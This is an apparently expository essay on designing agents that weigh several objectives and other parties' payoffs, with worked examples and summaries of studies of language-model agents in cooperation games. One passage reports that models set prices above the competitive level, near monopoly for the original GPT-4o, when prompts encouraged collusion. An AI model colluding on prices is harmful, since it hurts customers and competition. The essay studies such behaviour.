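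A high $\eta$ makes the agent slow to respond when its owner's preferences change. Pitis illustrates this with preferences that shift over the first ten days, from play now to a liking for play every so often:

| $\eta$ | What the agent does | Value by day 1's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
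| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works for good | 3.200 |

At 0.98, the agent gets nearly all the value that day 1's plan offered, but it keeps working for weeks after the preferences have finished changing. At 1, it ignores the change altogether. A business's priorities are bound to change, so for an agent that works for one, the last 0.002 doesn't seem worth ignoring those changes.

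### Which assumption should go?

The owner who preferred a coin flip between two lopsided results to either result already violates expected-utility theory, so a critic could reject the theory. But this may not help, because Jackson and Yariv's impossibility result doesn't use lotteries. Letting one objective decide everything is consistent but defeats the purpose of having several.

The most promising assumption to relax is time invariance, which isn't on the list of axioms. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) distinguishes time invariance, which means ranking future plans in the same way whatever the date, from time consistency, which means sticking to a plan. The two properties always go together for a single person with a constant discount factor. Millner and Heal prove that a weighted sum of people's utilities can have either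 property but not both when their discount factors differ. Fixed weights make the sum time invariant, while time consistency requires each person's weight to shrink each period by their own discount factor. Jackson and Yariv had built time invariance into their definition of consistency, and Pitis's impossibility result relies on a similar assumption that history doesn't matter.

Millner and Heal argue for letting weights change over time, using the example of twins who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives each twin half. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share and Bertha has saved most of hers. A planner with fixed weights would now take money from Bertha to make their holdings equal again, which most people would find unfair. But when each generation of a country's citizens decides how much oil to extract, there is less reason to expect later generations to follow the first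 generation's weights.

By this reasoning, an agreement between the same shop and the same supplier should keep its original terms, and a new owner should be free to set new weights. I'd qualify the comparison with the twins, though. Ada received her money early, but an impatient supplier's weight shrinks at the same rate even if its early payments never arrived.

### Would a single discount factor do?

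The impossibility disappears if every objective has the same discount factor. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the factors differed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that economists treat the discount factor as part of a person's preferences, while reinforcement learning researchers often treat it as a setting that keeps training stable. If the factors were only training settings, using the same one for every objective doesn't override anyone's preferences.

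In Pitis's example, though, a common discount factor makes the agent play forever, because 0.5 beats 0.3 every day. The agent is then consistent, and its choice is right by its own scores. If the owner still thinks the partnership deserves the time, the scores must omit something. Suppose a week spent on it yields 0.3 immediately and another 0.1 in every later week. At a common factor of 0.9, that week is worth 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, so the agent starts immediately and has no reason to change its mind. Many apparent differences in time horizon are probably differences in when effects arrive, which the forecast can include.

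Real differences in how people discount the future are harder to remove. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) makes a case for taking the geometric average of their discount factors, which for 0.5 and 0.9 is about 0.67. But that argument concerns single payments on given dates, while a partnership produces a stream of payments. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) cites a proof that if every member must endorse a common rate, the group ends up following just one member's time preference.

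Another option is to rank policies by average reward per step, without discounting. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) recommend this for tasks with no natural end. Averaging gives each policy a single number to compare. With discounting, one policy can rank above another from some starting points and below it from others, so an agent that can't represent the ideal policy may have no clear second best.

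Averaging leaves open how much each objective should count. With a plain average, play scores 0.5 and work 0.3, so the agent plays. Naik and colleagues show that the average discounted value, over the situations a policy leads to, equals the average reward divided by $1-\gamma$. Pitis's two objectives therefore get weights of 2 for play and 10 for work. With these weights, playing scores 1 and working scores 3, so the agent works every day. Pitis objects that the agent misses the chance to play on day 1, which would have made that day better without making later days worse.

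A worse fault for the shop is that a long-run average ignores anything that happens only a limited number of times, so squeezing the supplier once doesn't lower the average if the supplier eventually forgives the shop. The conversion into weights also requires constant discount factors. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) points out that the conversion fails when discounting depends on what the agent does, as it would if squeezing the supplier made another deal less likely.

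None of these remedies covers rules that are more complicated than a weighted sum. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) give the example of three employees who share tasks involving toxic substances. A large dose in one day is dangerous, but so are a high total over a month and a high average over the years. Existing methods apply a non-linear penalty for exposure on only one of these timescales, and Mertens and colleagues find that the choice of timescale changes the best work schedule. The shop's agent faces the same difficulty with a supplier that can't survive a week without cash or a year on thin margins.

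## What changes when an agent also values what others receive?

A selfish agent pays its supplier only if it wants more deals. An agent that also values the supplier's income has a reason to pay even for the last delivery before the supplier retires. The form of the value function determines how strong that reason is and whether a dishonest supplier can exploit it.

### Altruism, inequity aversion and "what if everyone did this?"

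In the shop's dilemma, each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one side defects, it gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Let $x$ be the shop's payoff and $y$ the supplier's.

An altruistic value function adds the supplier's payoff, multiplied by a weight $k$:

$$U = x + ky$$

If the supplier ships good stock, paying is at least as good as withholding once $k$ reaches 0.5, as with the retiring supplier. If the supplier ships seconds, paying scores $3k$ and withholding scores $1 + k$, so the threshold is again 0.5. In both cases, paying lowers the shop's payoff by 1 and raises the supplier's by 2, so the agent doesn't need to predict what the supplier will do.

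Biologists use the same comparison, called Hamilton's rule, to explain why animals help their relatives. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a lioness who can feed her sister's starving cub. The benefit is one cub, and the cost is a quarter of a cub, because her own healthy cub gets less food. The sister's cub counts for half, since it shares at most half of the lioness's genes. Half of one is more than a quarter, so she should feed it.

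The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different value function in 1999, which penalises gaps between the payoffs:

$$U = x - a\max(y-x,\,0) - b\max(x-y,\,0)$$

Here $a$ is the penalty per point for being behind and $b$ is the penalty per point for being ahead. When the stock is good, paying scores 2 and withholding scores $3 - 3b$, so paying is at least as good once $b$ reaches 1/3. When the stock is seconds, paying scores $-3a$ and withholding scores 1, so no positive penalties can make paying the better choice.

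A third kind of agent, *homo moralis*, partly asks what it would get if everyone acted as it does. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, take the idea from the economists Alger and Weibull. In its simplest form, the value function is

$$U = (1-m)\,\pi(s,t) + m\,\pi(s,s)$$

where $\pi(s,t)$ is the agent's own payoff from doing $s$ when its partner does $t$, and $m$ is the moral weight. Against good stock, paying scores 2 and withholding scores $3(1-m) + m = 3 - 2m$. Against seconds, paying scores $2m$ and withholding scores 1. Both comparisons switch at 0.5.

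| Value function | Pays for good stock if | Pays for seconds if |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | $k \ge 0.5$ | $k \ge 0.5$ |
| Inequity aversion | $b \ge 1/3$ | never |
| *Homo moralis* | $m \ge 0.5$ | $m \ge 0.5$ |

The moral term in *Homo moralis* is the payoff the shop would get if the supplier copied it, so the agent doesn't value the supplier's income for its own sake. This imagined copying has the same effect as grim trigger in repeated trade. A patient selfish agent pays when $2 \ge 3(1-d) + d$, which is the moral agent's condition for good stock with $d$ in place of $m$. The designer also has to decide which actions count as "the same" for a buyer and a seller. Here, paying corresponds to shipping good stock.

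### Which of these agents can a selfish supplier exploit?

An altruist with a $k$ of 0.6 pays for substandard goods every week. The supplier gets 3 and the shop gets 0, and since honest trade would earn the supplier only 2, a selfish supplier has no reason to change. A *homo moralis* agent with an $m$ of 0.6 is equally easy to exploit. Paying is the correct choice under the altruist's own value function, because it scores 1.8 and withholding payment scores 1.6. But the shop's owner bears the loss and may not have intended to subsidise a dishonest supplier.

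The inequity-averse agent never pays a supplier that it knows to be cheating. Its weakness is that it needs to trust the supplier before it will cooperate. If $p$ is the chance of good stock, paying is at least as good when

$$p \ge \frac{1+3a}{3(a+b)}$$

With a $b$ of 0.6 and no penalty for being behind, the agent cooperates only if it believes good stock is at least 56% likely. Adding a penalty for being behind, with an $a$ of 0.5, raises that threshold to 76%. Two such agents can both defect even though each would cooperate with a cooperator.

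Altruists can face the same difficulty under other payoffs. In a theoretical analysis, *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) finds that a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium can coexist when fear of exploitation outweighs the temptation to defect. Cooperation can also break down when agents have correct beliefs about each other but aren't confident enough in them. Evidence about a partner may therefore promote cooperation more than extra altruism would.

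One reply to the exploitation objection changes what *homo moralis* universalises. Suppose the agent sees the stock before it pays, and compares the rule "always cooperate" with the rule "cooperate unless the other side has already cheated". If everyone followed either rule, nobody would cheat, so the moral term is the same for both. The second rule loses less to actual cheats, so the agent prefers it. This protects an agent that moves second, but one that must pay in advance still depends on the supplier's honesty.

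The payoffs can also make an altruist selective. If stolen goods were hard to resell, so that cheating a cooperator earned only 2.2 instead of 3, an altruist would pay for good stock at any $k$ above 0.1, but for substandard stock only at $k$ above 0.83. An altruist with $k = 0.4$ would therefore pay honest suppliers but not cheats.

### How concern substitutes for patience

An altruist with a $k$ of 0.25 won't pay a retiring supplier, because paying scores 2.5 and withholding scores 3. In weekly trade, though, even this much concern lowers the patience that the agent needs. Against a supplier that plays grim trigger, a selfish agent pays if its discount factor, including the chance that trade continues, is at least $(T-R)/(T-P)$. For the altruist, $T$ is still 3, since the cheated supplier gets nothing, while $R$ becomes $2+2k$ and $P$ becomes $1+k$. The threshold is therefore

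$$d \ge \frac{3-(2+2k)}{3-(1+k)} = \frac{1-2k}{2-k}$$

At a $k$ of 0.25 this is 0.5/1.75, or about 0.29, compared with 0.50 for a selfish agent. The same substitution works for the other two value functions:

| Weight ($k$, $b$ or $m$) | Altruism | Inequity aversion | *Homo moralis* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.17 |

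(A weight of 0.25 means something different in each column, so the table doesn't rank the three by kindness.)

Concern for the supplier also helps when the supplier rarely notices a squeeze. If it detects one squeeze in ten, a selfish agent needs a discount factor of at least 0.91 to keep cooperating. An altruist with a $k$ of 0.25 needs only 0.80, because a squeeze gains it only 0.5 and losing good relations lowers its value by 1.25 a week instead of 1. If the supplier never notices, the agent pays only if $k$ is at least 0.5, however patient it is.

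An agent's concern for what others receive can make up for its own lack of patience, but not for its partner's. A considerate shop still needs a supplier that is patient or considerate enough to ship good stock.

### From a weight to an angle

Psychologists often describe concern for others as an angle, called social value orientation. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) distinguishes people by what they try to maximise. Competitive people try to maximise their lead over others, prosocial people the combined total, and altruistic people what others receive.

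On a graph with the agent's own payoff $x$ on the horizontal axis and the other's payoff $y$ on the vertical axis, the angle $\theta$ is the direction in which the agent's value rises fastest. An agent that maximises $x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta$ ranks options the same way as one that maximises $x + y\tan\theta$, so $k = \tan\theta$ for angles below 90°. A selfish agent is at 0°, a prosocial one at 45°, where $k$ is 1, and a competitive one at −45°. A $k$ of 0.25 corresponds to 14°, and the shop's threshold of 0.5 to 27°. At 90°, the agent ignores its own payoff.

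*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) uses the angle differently, as a target for how reward should be split between each agent and the others. The agent earns its own reward minus a penalty for any difference between the target angle and the actual one. At 45° the target is equal shares, so the agent is penalized whether the others fall behind or get ahead. It therefore resembles an inequity-averse agent more than an altruist with a $k$ of 1.

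McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play games of 1,000 steps. HarvestPatch is a variant of the apple-picking game Harvest. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. Some populations had a single angle, while in others the angles varied around an average. These are some of the group totals, followed by an equality score on which 1 means identical rewards:

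| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All at 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |
| All at 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |

The selfish agents exhausted the apples or left the river dirty. The all-altruist populations earned much more reward, but a few agents received most of it. Every agent valued the others getting apples, but some still had to collect them, so most agents specialised in helping and a few in collecting.

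McKee and colleagues credit diversity with better results for the typical agent. In HarvestPatch, the median reward was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 and 4.2. But they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the high average concern for others may explain much of the advantage. At 45°, the only average they tested with both kinds of population, mixing made little difference compared with the variation between runs. When average concern was high, a wider spread of angles was associated with slightly higher medians in HarvestPatch, but there was no significant effect in Cleanup.

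### When the total rises and one member loses everything

An altruistic agent that values the group's total payoff may accept a large loss for one member if the total rises slightly. Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021), in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, give the example of a fully cooperative car that would wait at a crossroads indefinitely if this shortened the average journey.

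Ivanov and colleagues also added a third move, "sacrifice", to a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each agent 10. An agent that sacrifices receives 0 so that its partner gets 21. The agents maximise a mixture of their own reward and the group total, and with two agents the weight on the total equals $k$. Against a cooperating partner, sacrificing scores $21k$ and cooperating scores $10 + 10k$, so sacrificing is better once $k$ passes 0.91, even though it raises the total only from 20 to 21. Cooperating becomes better than defecting at $k = 0.5$. When the researchers trained simple learning agents with values of $k$ spaced 0.1 apart, the agents began to cooperate at 0.4 and to sacrifice at 0.9.

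The same thing happened in Eldorado, a survival game in which two agents gather food and water and can rob each other. The researchers used their method, BAROCCO, to train agents to maximise the group's total. These agents survived longer overall than selfish agents did, but one agent collected all the resources. When self-interest was given half the weight, neither agent starved for the other's benefit, and both survived. The group also did best at that weight, so in this case self-interest improved both the total and its distribution.

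Another remedy is to maximise the smaller of the two payoffs, which also led both agents to survive in Eldorado. In Harvest, selfish agents gathered about 200 apples and agents that maximised the total gathered more than 800. Agents that maximised the minimum gathered slightly fewer than those that maximised the total, but shared the apples much more evenly. To do this, they had to compare forecasts of each agent's long-run reward. When other methods applied the minimum to the rewards at each step, results collapsed, because five agents rarely all pick an apple at the same moment.

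These findings come from only three runs per condition, and the sacrifice in Eldorado appeared with only one of the two learning methods. In Harvest, agents trained on a simple mix of the rewards gathered more apples than agents trained with BAROCCO.

A third remedy builds fairness into the formula. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine the two payoffs as

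$$U = \left(c\,x^{\rho} + (1-c)\,y^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $c$ is the weight on the agent's own payoff and a lower $\rho$ means more concern for equality. At a $\rho$ of 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. Take the shop's choice between keeping a whole season's profit, (10, 0), and sharing a smaller one, (4, 4). With equal weights, the weighted sum scores these 5 and 4. At a $\rho$ of 0.5 they score 2.5 and 4, so the agent shares.

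Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where half of all attempts to clean failed. With their combined value function, both agents cleaned in 9 of 10 runs, compared with 2 runs for inequity-averse agents. When agents were selfish or maximised the pair's average reward, one always cleaned while the other picked apples. The pair earned 0.31 per step with the combined value function, 0.18 when maximising the average, 0.14 with inequity aversion and 0.12 when selfish.

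Further tests examined altruism and concern for equality separately. More altruism made the agents clean more, while more concern for equality made them divide the work and the apples more evenly without changing the total amount of cleaning. At the highest level of altruism, equality fell sharply, much as it did in McKee and colleagues' all-altruist populations. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their agents tend not to punish free riders, so the result may not carry over to groups with selfish members.

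### A taste for risk can look like concern

An agent may contribute to a group for reasons unrelated to the others' welfare. *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which agents keep their coins or put them into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by a known or uncertain factor and shares it equally. Each agent has two objectives, its share of the pot and the coins it kept. Its value function raises the share of the pot to a power and adds the coins. An exponent above 1 represents a taste for risk, because the pot's yield depends on what the others contribute and on the factor.

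Suppose two agents have 4 coins each and the multiplier is 1.5. If both contribute, each gets 6 from the pot. If only one contributes, the other gets 3 from the pot and still has its 4 coins. With an exponent of 1 on the pot payoff, keeping the coins is worth 7 and contributing is worth 6. An exponent of 2 makes contributing worth more, at $6^2 = 36$ compared with $3^2 + 4 = 13$ for keeping.

Orzan and colleagues trained 20 agents in randomly chosen groups of four, with multipliers from 0.5 to 6.5, and averaged the results of 20 runs. With an exponent of 0.5, agents moved strongly towards keeping their coins in every kind of game, but with exponents of 2 or more they contributed far more often.

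Contributing more can leave the group worse off. At a multiplier of 0.5, the pot loses half of what the agents put in, yet risk-seeking agents sometimes contributed. The exponent also makes the choice depend on the unit. If we counted the example's coins in tens, contributing would score $0.6^2 = 0.36$ and keeping would score $0.3^2 + 0.4 = 0.49$, so the agent with an exponent of 2 would keep its coins.

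### Training a language model to universalise

A designer can also teach a value function to a language model through examples. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 400 prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. Each example worked through the reasoning and gave the best strategy for a *homo moralis* agent with an $m$ of 0.5. A second copy learned from 400 examples with a purely selfish agent. The researchers then tested each model 50 times on six dilemmas. For comparison, they used earlier results from 112 people:

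| | Cooperates when moving first | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Selfish version | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Moral version | 98% | 89% | 6% |
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |

The moral version rewards cooperation and refuses to reward defection, as expected of an agent that universalises a whole strategy. But the original model, whose social behaviour came from its general training, did almost the same. The two differed most clearly in a dilemma with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10. Mutual cooperation gives each side 45, but if the first mover always cooperates and the second always defects, players who take each role half the time average (90 + 10)/2 = 50. A universalising agent should therefore defect when it moves second. The moral version's rate of cooperation after the first mover cooperated fell to 32%,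 while the original model's was 90%.

Lu and colleagues also fitted a value function to the models' choices, with a moral weight $m$ and separate penalties for being behind and being ahead. The estimated $m$ rose from 0.05 to 0.41, near the target. Describing the moral preference in the prompt, without fine-tuning, produced plenty of cooperation but didn't make the model respond properly to the payoffs.

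The fine-tuned models weren't fully consistent. The selfish version always cooperated when it moved first, although it would have earned more by defecting, according to its own stated expectations. The moral version expected its partners to return cooperation 80% of the time, but people in the earlier experiment returned it 31% of the time. If the moral version moved first against such people, they would exploit it in about 70% of deals.

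The researchers also had the models set prices for two competing firms. With prompts that implicitly encouraged collusion, all of them priced above the competitive level. The original GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price, the selfish version charged less, and the moral version charged least. With prompts that emphasised competition, the original model priced modestly above the competitive level, the selfish version priced at that level, and the moral version priced well below it.

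Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that moral preferences could make markets more competitive, but that is hard to derive from the formula. The moral term is based on what a firm would earn if both firms set the same price, so it is highest at the monopoly price. A strict *homo moralis* seller should therefore charge more than a selfish one, unless it also imagines itself as a customer. The model may have learned a looser idea of moral behaviour than the one in its examples. Low prices help customers, but a firm that prices below the competitive level gives up profit, and its owner may not have agreed to that.

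### Where do the weights come from?

Each of these value functions contains a number that someone must choose. Butler and Egerstedt apply Hamilton's rule to robots by replacing genetic relatedness with the importance of the other robot's task divided by the importance of the robot's own task. They simulated eight robots that travelled to different destinations and pushed each other apart when they came close. In one run, the first robot's task had an importance of 1,000,000, the second's 1,000 and the others' 1. The others made way, and some moved away from their own destinations.

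Butler and Egerstedt prove that, under their rule, the other robots' progress outweighs any one robot's setback when each robot's progress is weighted by its importance. If one robot has an importance of a million, its slight progress can outweigh large setbacks to the rest. They take the importance values as given, and their simulation did not compare the rule with another method.

In the experiments with learning agents, researchers mostly chose weights by trying several and keeping those that worked. Wei and colleagues chose different fairness settings for Cleanup and Harvest. In Ivanov and colleagues' experiments, the best weight on the group total was 0.5 with one learning method in Eldorado and 1 in Harvest. Such weights help a particular group score well in a particular game, but they don't establish how much a supplier's loss ought to matter to a shop.

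The exact value of the weight $k$ often makes no difference. In the shop's dilemma, every $k$ above 0.5 leads the agent to pay. In the sacrifice game, any $k$ between 0.5 and 0.91 makes cooperation the best response to cooperation. An owner therefore often needs only a range for $k$, though the range changes with the stakes. The owner can check a proposed weight against deals close to the threshold. With a $k$ of 0.6, the agent gives up £6 to spare the supplier a loss of £11, but not to spare it a loss of £9. If either choice seems wrong to the owner, the weight needs to change.

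## Do language-model agents give up short-term gains to keep cooperation going?

Most language-model agents act on a goal in a prompt and tendencies learned in training, with no explicit weight on the supplier's income that an owner could inspect. Researchers therefore watch them play games to find out how they trade immediate gain against later cooperation. Recent models usually take the short-term gain when they meet a partner only once. Many cooperate when the game gives a selfish player a reason to, but how reliably they do so depends on their partners, the prompt and how much of the past they have access to.

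### Six models in four dilemmas

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points. The models met in every combination and made more than 50,000 decisions.

One of the four games is a prisoner's dilemma with the shop's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the public goods game, each of three players either keeps 1 point or puts it into a pot, which grows by half and is split equally. A contributed point returns only 0.5 to its owner, so each player scores more by keeping it. But all three end with 1.5 points if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does.

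In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each player gets that amount. If they differ, the player who named the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. If both name 5, each gets 5, but a player who undercuts to 4 gets 6, and the same reasoning at each lower price leads both to name 2. In the trust game, an investor and a partner get 10 each if the investor invests and the partner shares the returns. If the partner keeps everything, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets 0. If neither cooperates, each gets 4.

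In single-round games, the five newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its point in about 80% of cases. Defection earns the most points in a single round, so the models that defected were following the prompt's instructions. A shop owner who tells an agent only to maximise profit therefore shouldn't expect it to pay a supplier who is retiring and won't deal with the shop again.

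### Mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues then added four arrangements under which a selfish player can gain by cooperating. Repeated play and reputation work through a partner's future response, while mediation and contracts can work in a single deal.

A mediator is a third party that makes the move for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read beforehand. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both the shop and the supplier if both delegate, and defects for whichever one delegates alone. If the supplier delegates, the shop gets 2 by delegating too, and at most 1 by acting for itself, because the mediator then ships seconds for the supplier. If the supplier doesn't delegate, the shop earns the same by delegating as by defecting. Delegating is therefore never the worse choice, even for a selfish agent.

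A contract sets payments between the players based on what each does. Suppose a side that defects must pay the other 1.5. If the supplier ships good stock, withholding payment now earns the shop 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and paying the bill earns 2. If the supplier ships seconds, withholding earns 1, because the two penalties cancel out, and paying the bill earns 0 + 1.5 = 1.5. Paying the bill earns more in both cases, as it would with any penalty above 1.

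The models had to write these terms themselves. Each one proposed a mediator or a contract, all of them voted for the proposals they approved of, and they then played under the winner, with the option of not delegating or not signing. The table shows average payoffs over the four games, on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. (These figures are not cooperation rates.)

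| Arrangement | Equal mix of the six models | After selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Single round, nothing added | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with each partner's record | 0.32 | not measured |
| New partners, with the records of their past partners too | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediation did best, partly because a single good proposal is enough for the whole group. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Mediation did worse than contracts because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best move but then chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable".

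Agents can earn very different amounts even when the average across them is high. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice in these games.

The experiment also enforced contracts and mediation for free, so the payments always went through and the mediator always followed its plan. A shop would need a court, an escrow account or a trading platform for that, whereas repeated play needs only a partner who may come back.

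### When partners keep changing

In repeated play, each round had a 0.8 chance of being followed by another, and the models could see the last three rounds. With the shop's payoffs, grim trigger makes cooperation worthwhile even when that chance is 0.5, so the agents had plenty of reason to cooperate. The reputation games kept these settings but gave each player a new partner every round and showed them that partner's record. Average payoffs dropped from 0.59 to 0.32.

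They dropped further, to 0.23, when the record also covered how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. In theory, this information should help, because it shows when a partner defected only to punish a cheat. The models may have been bad at using that much history.

The models punished partners with bad records but did not reward partners with good ones. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. In the public goods and traveler's games, models other than Gemini defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds, and many players therefore had a bad record from the start.

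Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma. In the reputation games, the models cooperated more when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what the patience threshold implies. The models' cooperation there probably didn't come from a careful estimate of future gains.

### What selection for payoff does

The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which models that earn more than average become more common over 1,000 steps. With nothing added to the game, this selection lowered payoffs because it drove out the more cooperative models. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it brought payoffs close to the level of full cooperation. Models that could sustain a good relationship earned more than models that exploited their partners or misunderstood the arrangement.

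This result is encouraging for anyone who worries that competition will make agents more ruthless. But the simulation only changes how common each of the six models is, using payoffs from games they had already played. The models don't learn and no new strategies can appear, so the result doesn't show how well a contract would hold up against an agent trained to find loopholes in it.

### Longer memory can weaken cooperation

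Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that seeing more of the past often makes it harder for an agent to tell a bad partner from a good one that once made a mistake, though it ought to help. They tested seven open-weight models in the same four kinds of game. Two or three copies of one model played together for up to 500 rounds, with a 0.99 chance of continuing after each, and were prompted to aim for long-term reward. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

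Agents that could see no history mostly defected. Cooperation usually peaked when they could see five rounds or fewer, and then declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. These are some of the cooperation rates:

| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
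| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 51.2% | 31.8% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, public goods | 99.2% | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, traveler's dilemma | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Size alone doesn't explain who holds out, since GPT-OSS-120B is much larger than Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

Liu and colleagues suggest that old defections reduce cooperation when agents can still see them. An agent that sees only the last two rounds forgets a lapse after two rounds, which works much like forgiveness. An agent that sees the last 80 keeps rereading the lapse, its own retaliation and the partner's response. When they paired the two kinds of agent in the trust game, the one with the long memory cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout.

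The researchers counted words in the reasoning that the models wrote before each move. Words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as common as memory grew, but cooperative words such as "trust" and "sustain" became rarer, falling by 57% for GPT-OSS-20B. In the combinations where cooperation survived, the reasoning also mentioned the long term more. The agents seem to lose interest in future joint gains more than they become suspicious. Word counts can't show whether this loss of interest comes before or after cooperation fails, because an agent in a failed relationship has less cooperation to write about.

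Liu and colleagues separated the effect of the record's length from that of its content by keeping 80 rounds in the prompt but replacing 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation in the trust game recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the prompt's length isn't the main problem. The original drop in cooperation may still have been reasonable, because a sensible reciprocator would also cooperate more with a partner whose record looked consistently cooperative.

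They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game and from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, which it hadn't trained on. This is good evidence that the decline is avoidable. However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate regardless. Since it played only against copies of itself, the test doesn't show whether it would still refuse to pay a partner that cheats.

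Leaving out the written reasoning also helped in many cases. In the game where reasoning did the most harm to Llama-3.3-70B, the model cooperated in 6.9% of rounds when it reasoned and in all of them when it didn't.

### Too forgiving or too short-sighted

A high cooperation rate can come from an agent that reciprocates or from one that lets anybody exploit it. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tried to tell these apart by having five small models play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against fixed strategies, some generous and others extortionate. The researchers subtracted each model's cooperation rate with extortionists from its rate with generous partners.

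The two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, scored about zero on average, which means they treated both kinds of partner alike. Llama even cooperated more often after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. A supplier could get away with sending such an agent substandard goods for months.

The three reasoning models averaged 0.29, with scores of 0.53 for Qwen3-8B, 0.33 for a small DeepSeek model and 0.02 for Olmo-3-7B. They defected after being cheated, but their reasoning often covered only the current round. In this version of the game, if the partner cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating earns $3p$ and defecting earns $5p + (1-p) = 4p + 1$. Qwen3-8B wrote out this comparison and chose to defect. The comparison is correct for one round, but it leaves out how the partner will respond in the next.

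Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, reminding models that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total over the whole game. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.53 to 0.80, mainly because it kept cooperating with generous partners, but the sentence did not help the instruction-tuned model. So Qwen3-8B could already reciprocate and only needed a reminder to consider later rounds, but an agent that never retaliates needs a different fix.

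Their models also responded to reputation more sensibly than those in CoopEval. When a stranger had a public score from −5 to 5 and a short history, the reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high scorers than with low scorers, and the instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. A single score may be easier to use than a list of past encounters. But each game lasted one round and the researchers assigned the scores, so the models never had to build a good reputation among themselves.

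### Shared resources and shared risks

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, an early test of whether language models can share a resource without exhausting it, the same problem that learning agents face in Harvest. According to a summary by Liu and colleagues, most groups in GovSim failed to keep cooperating. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

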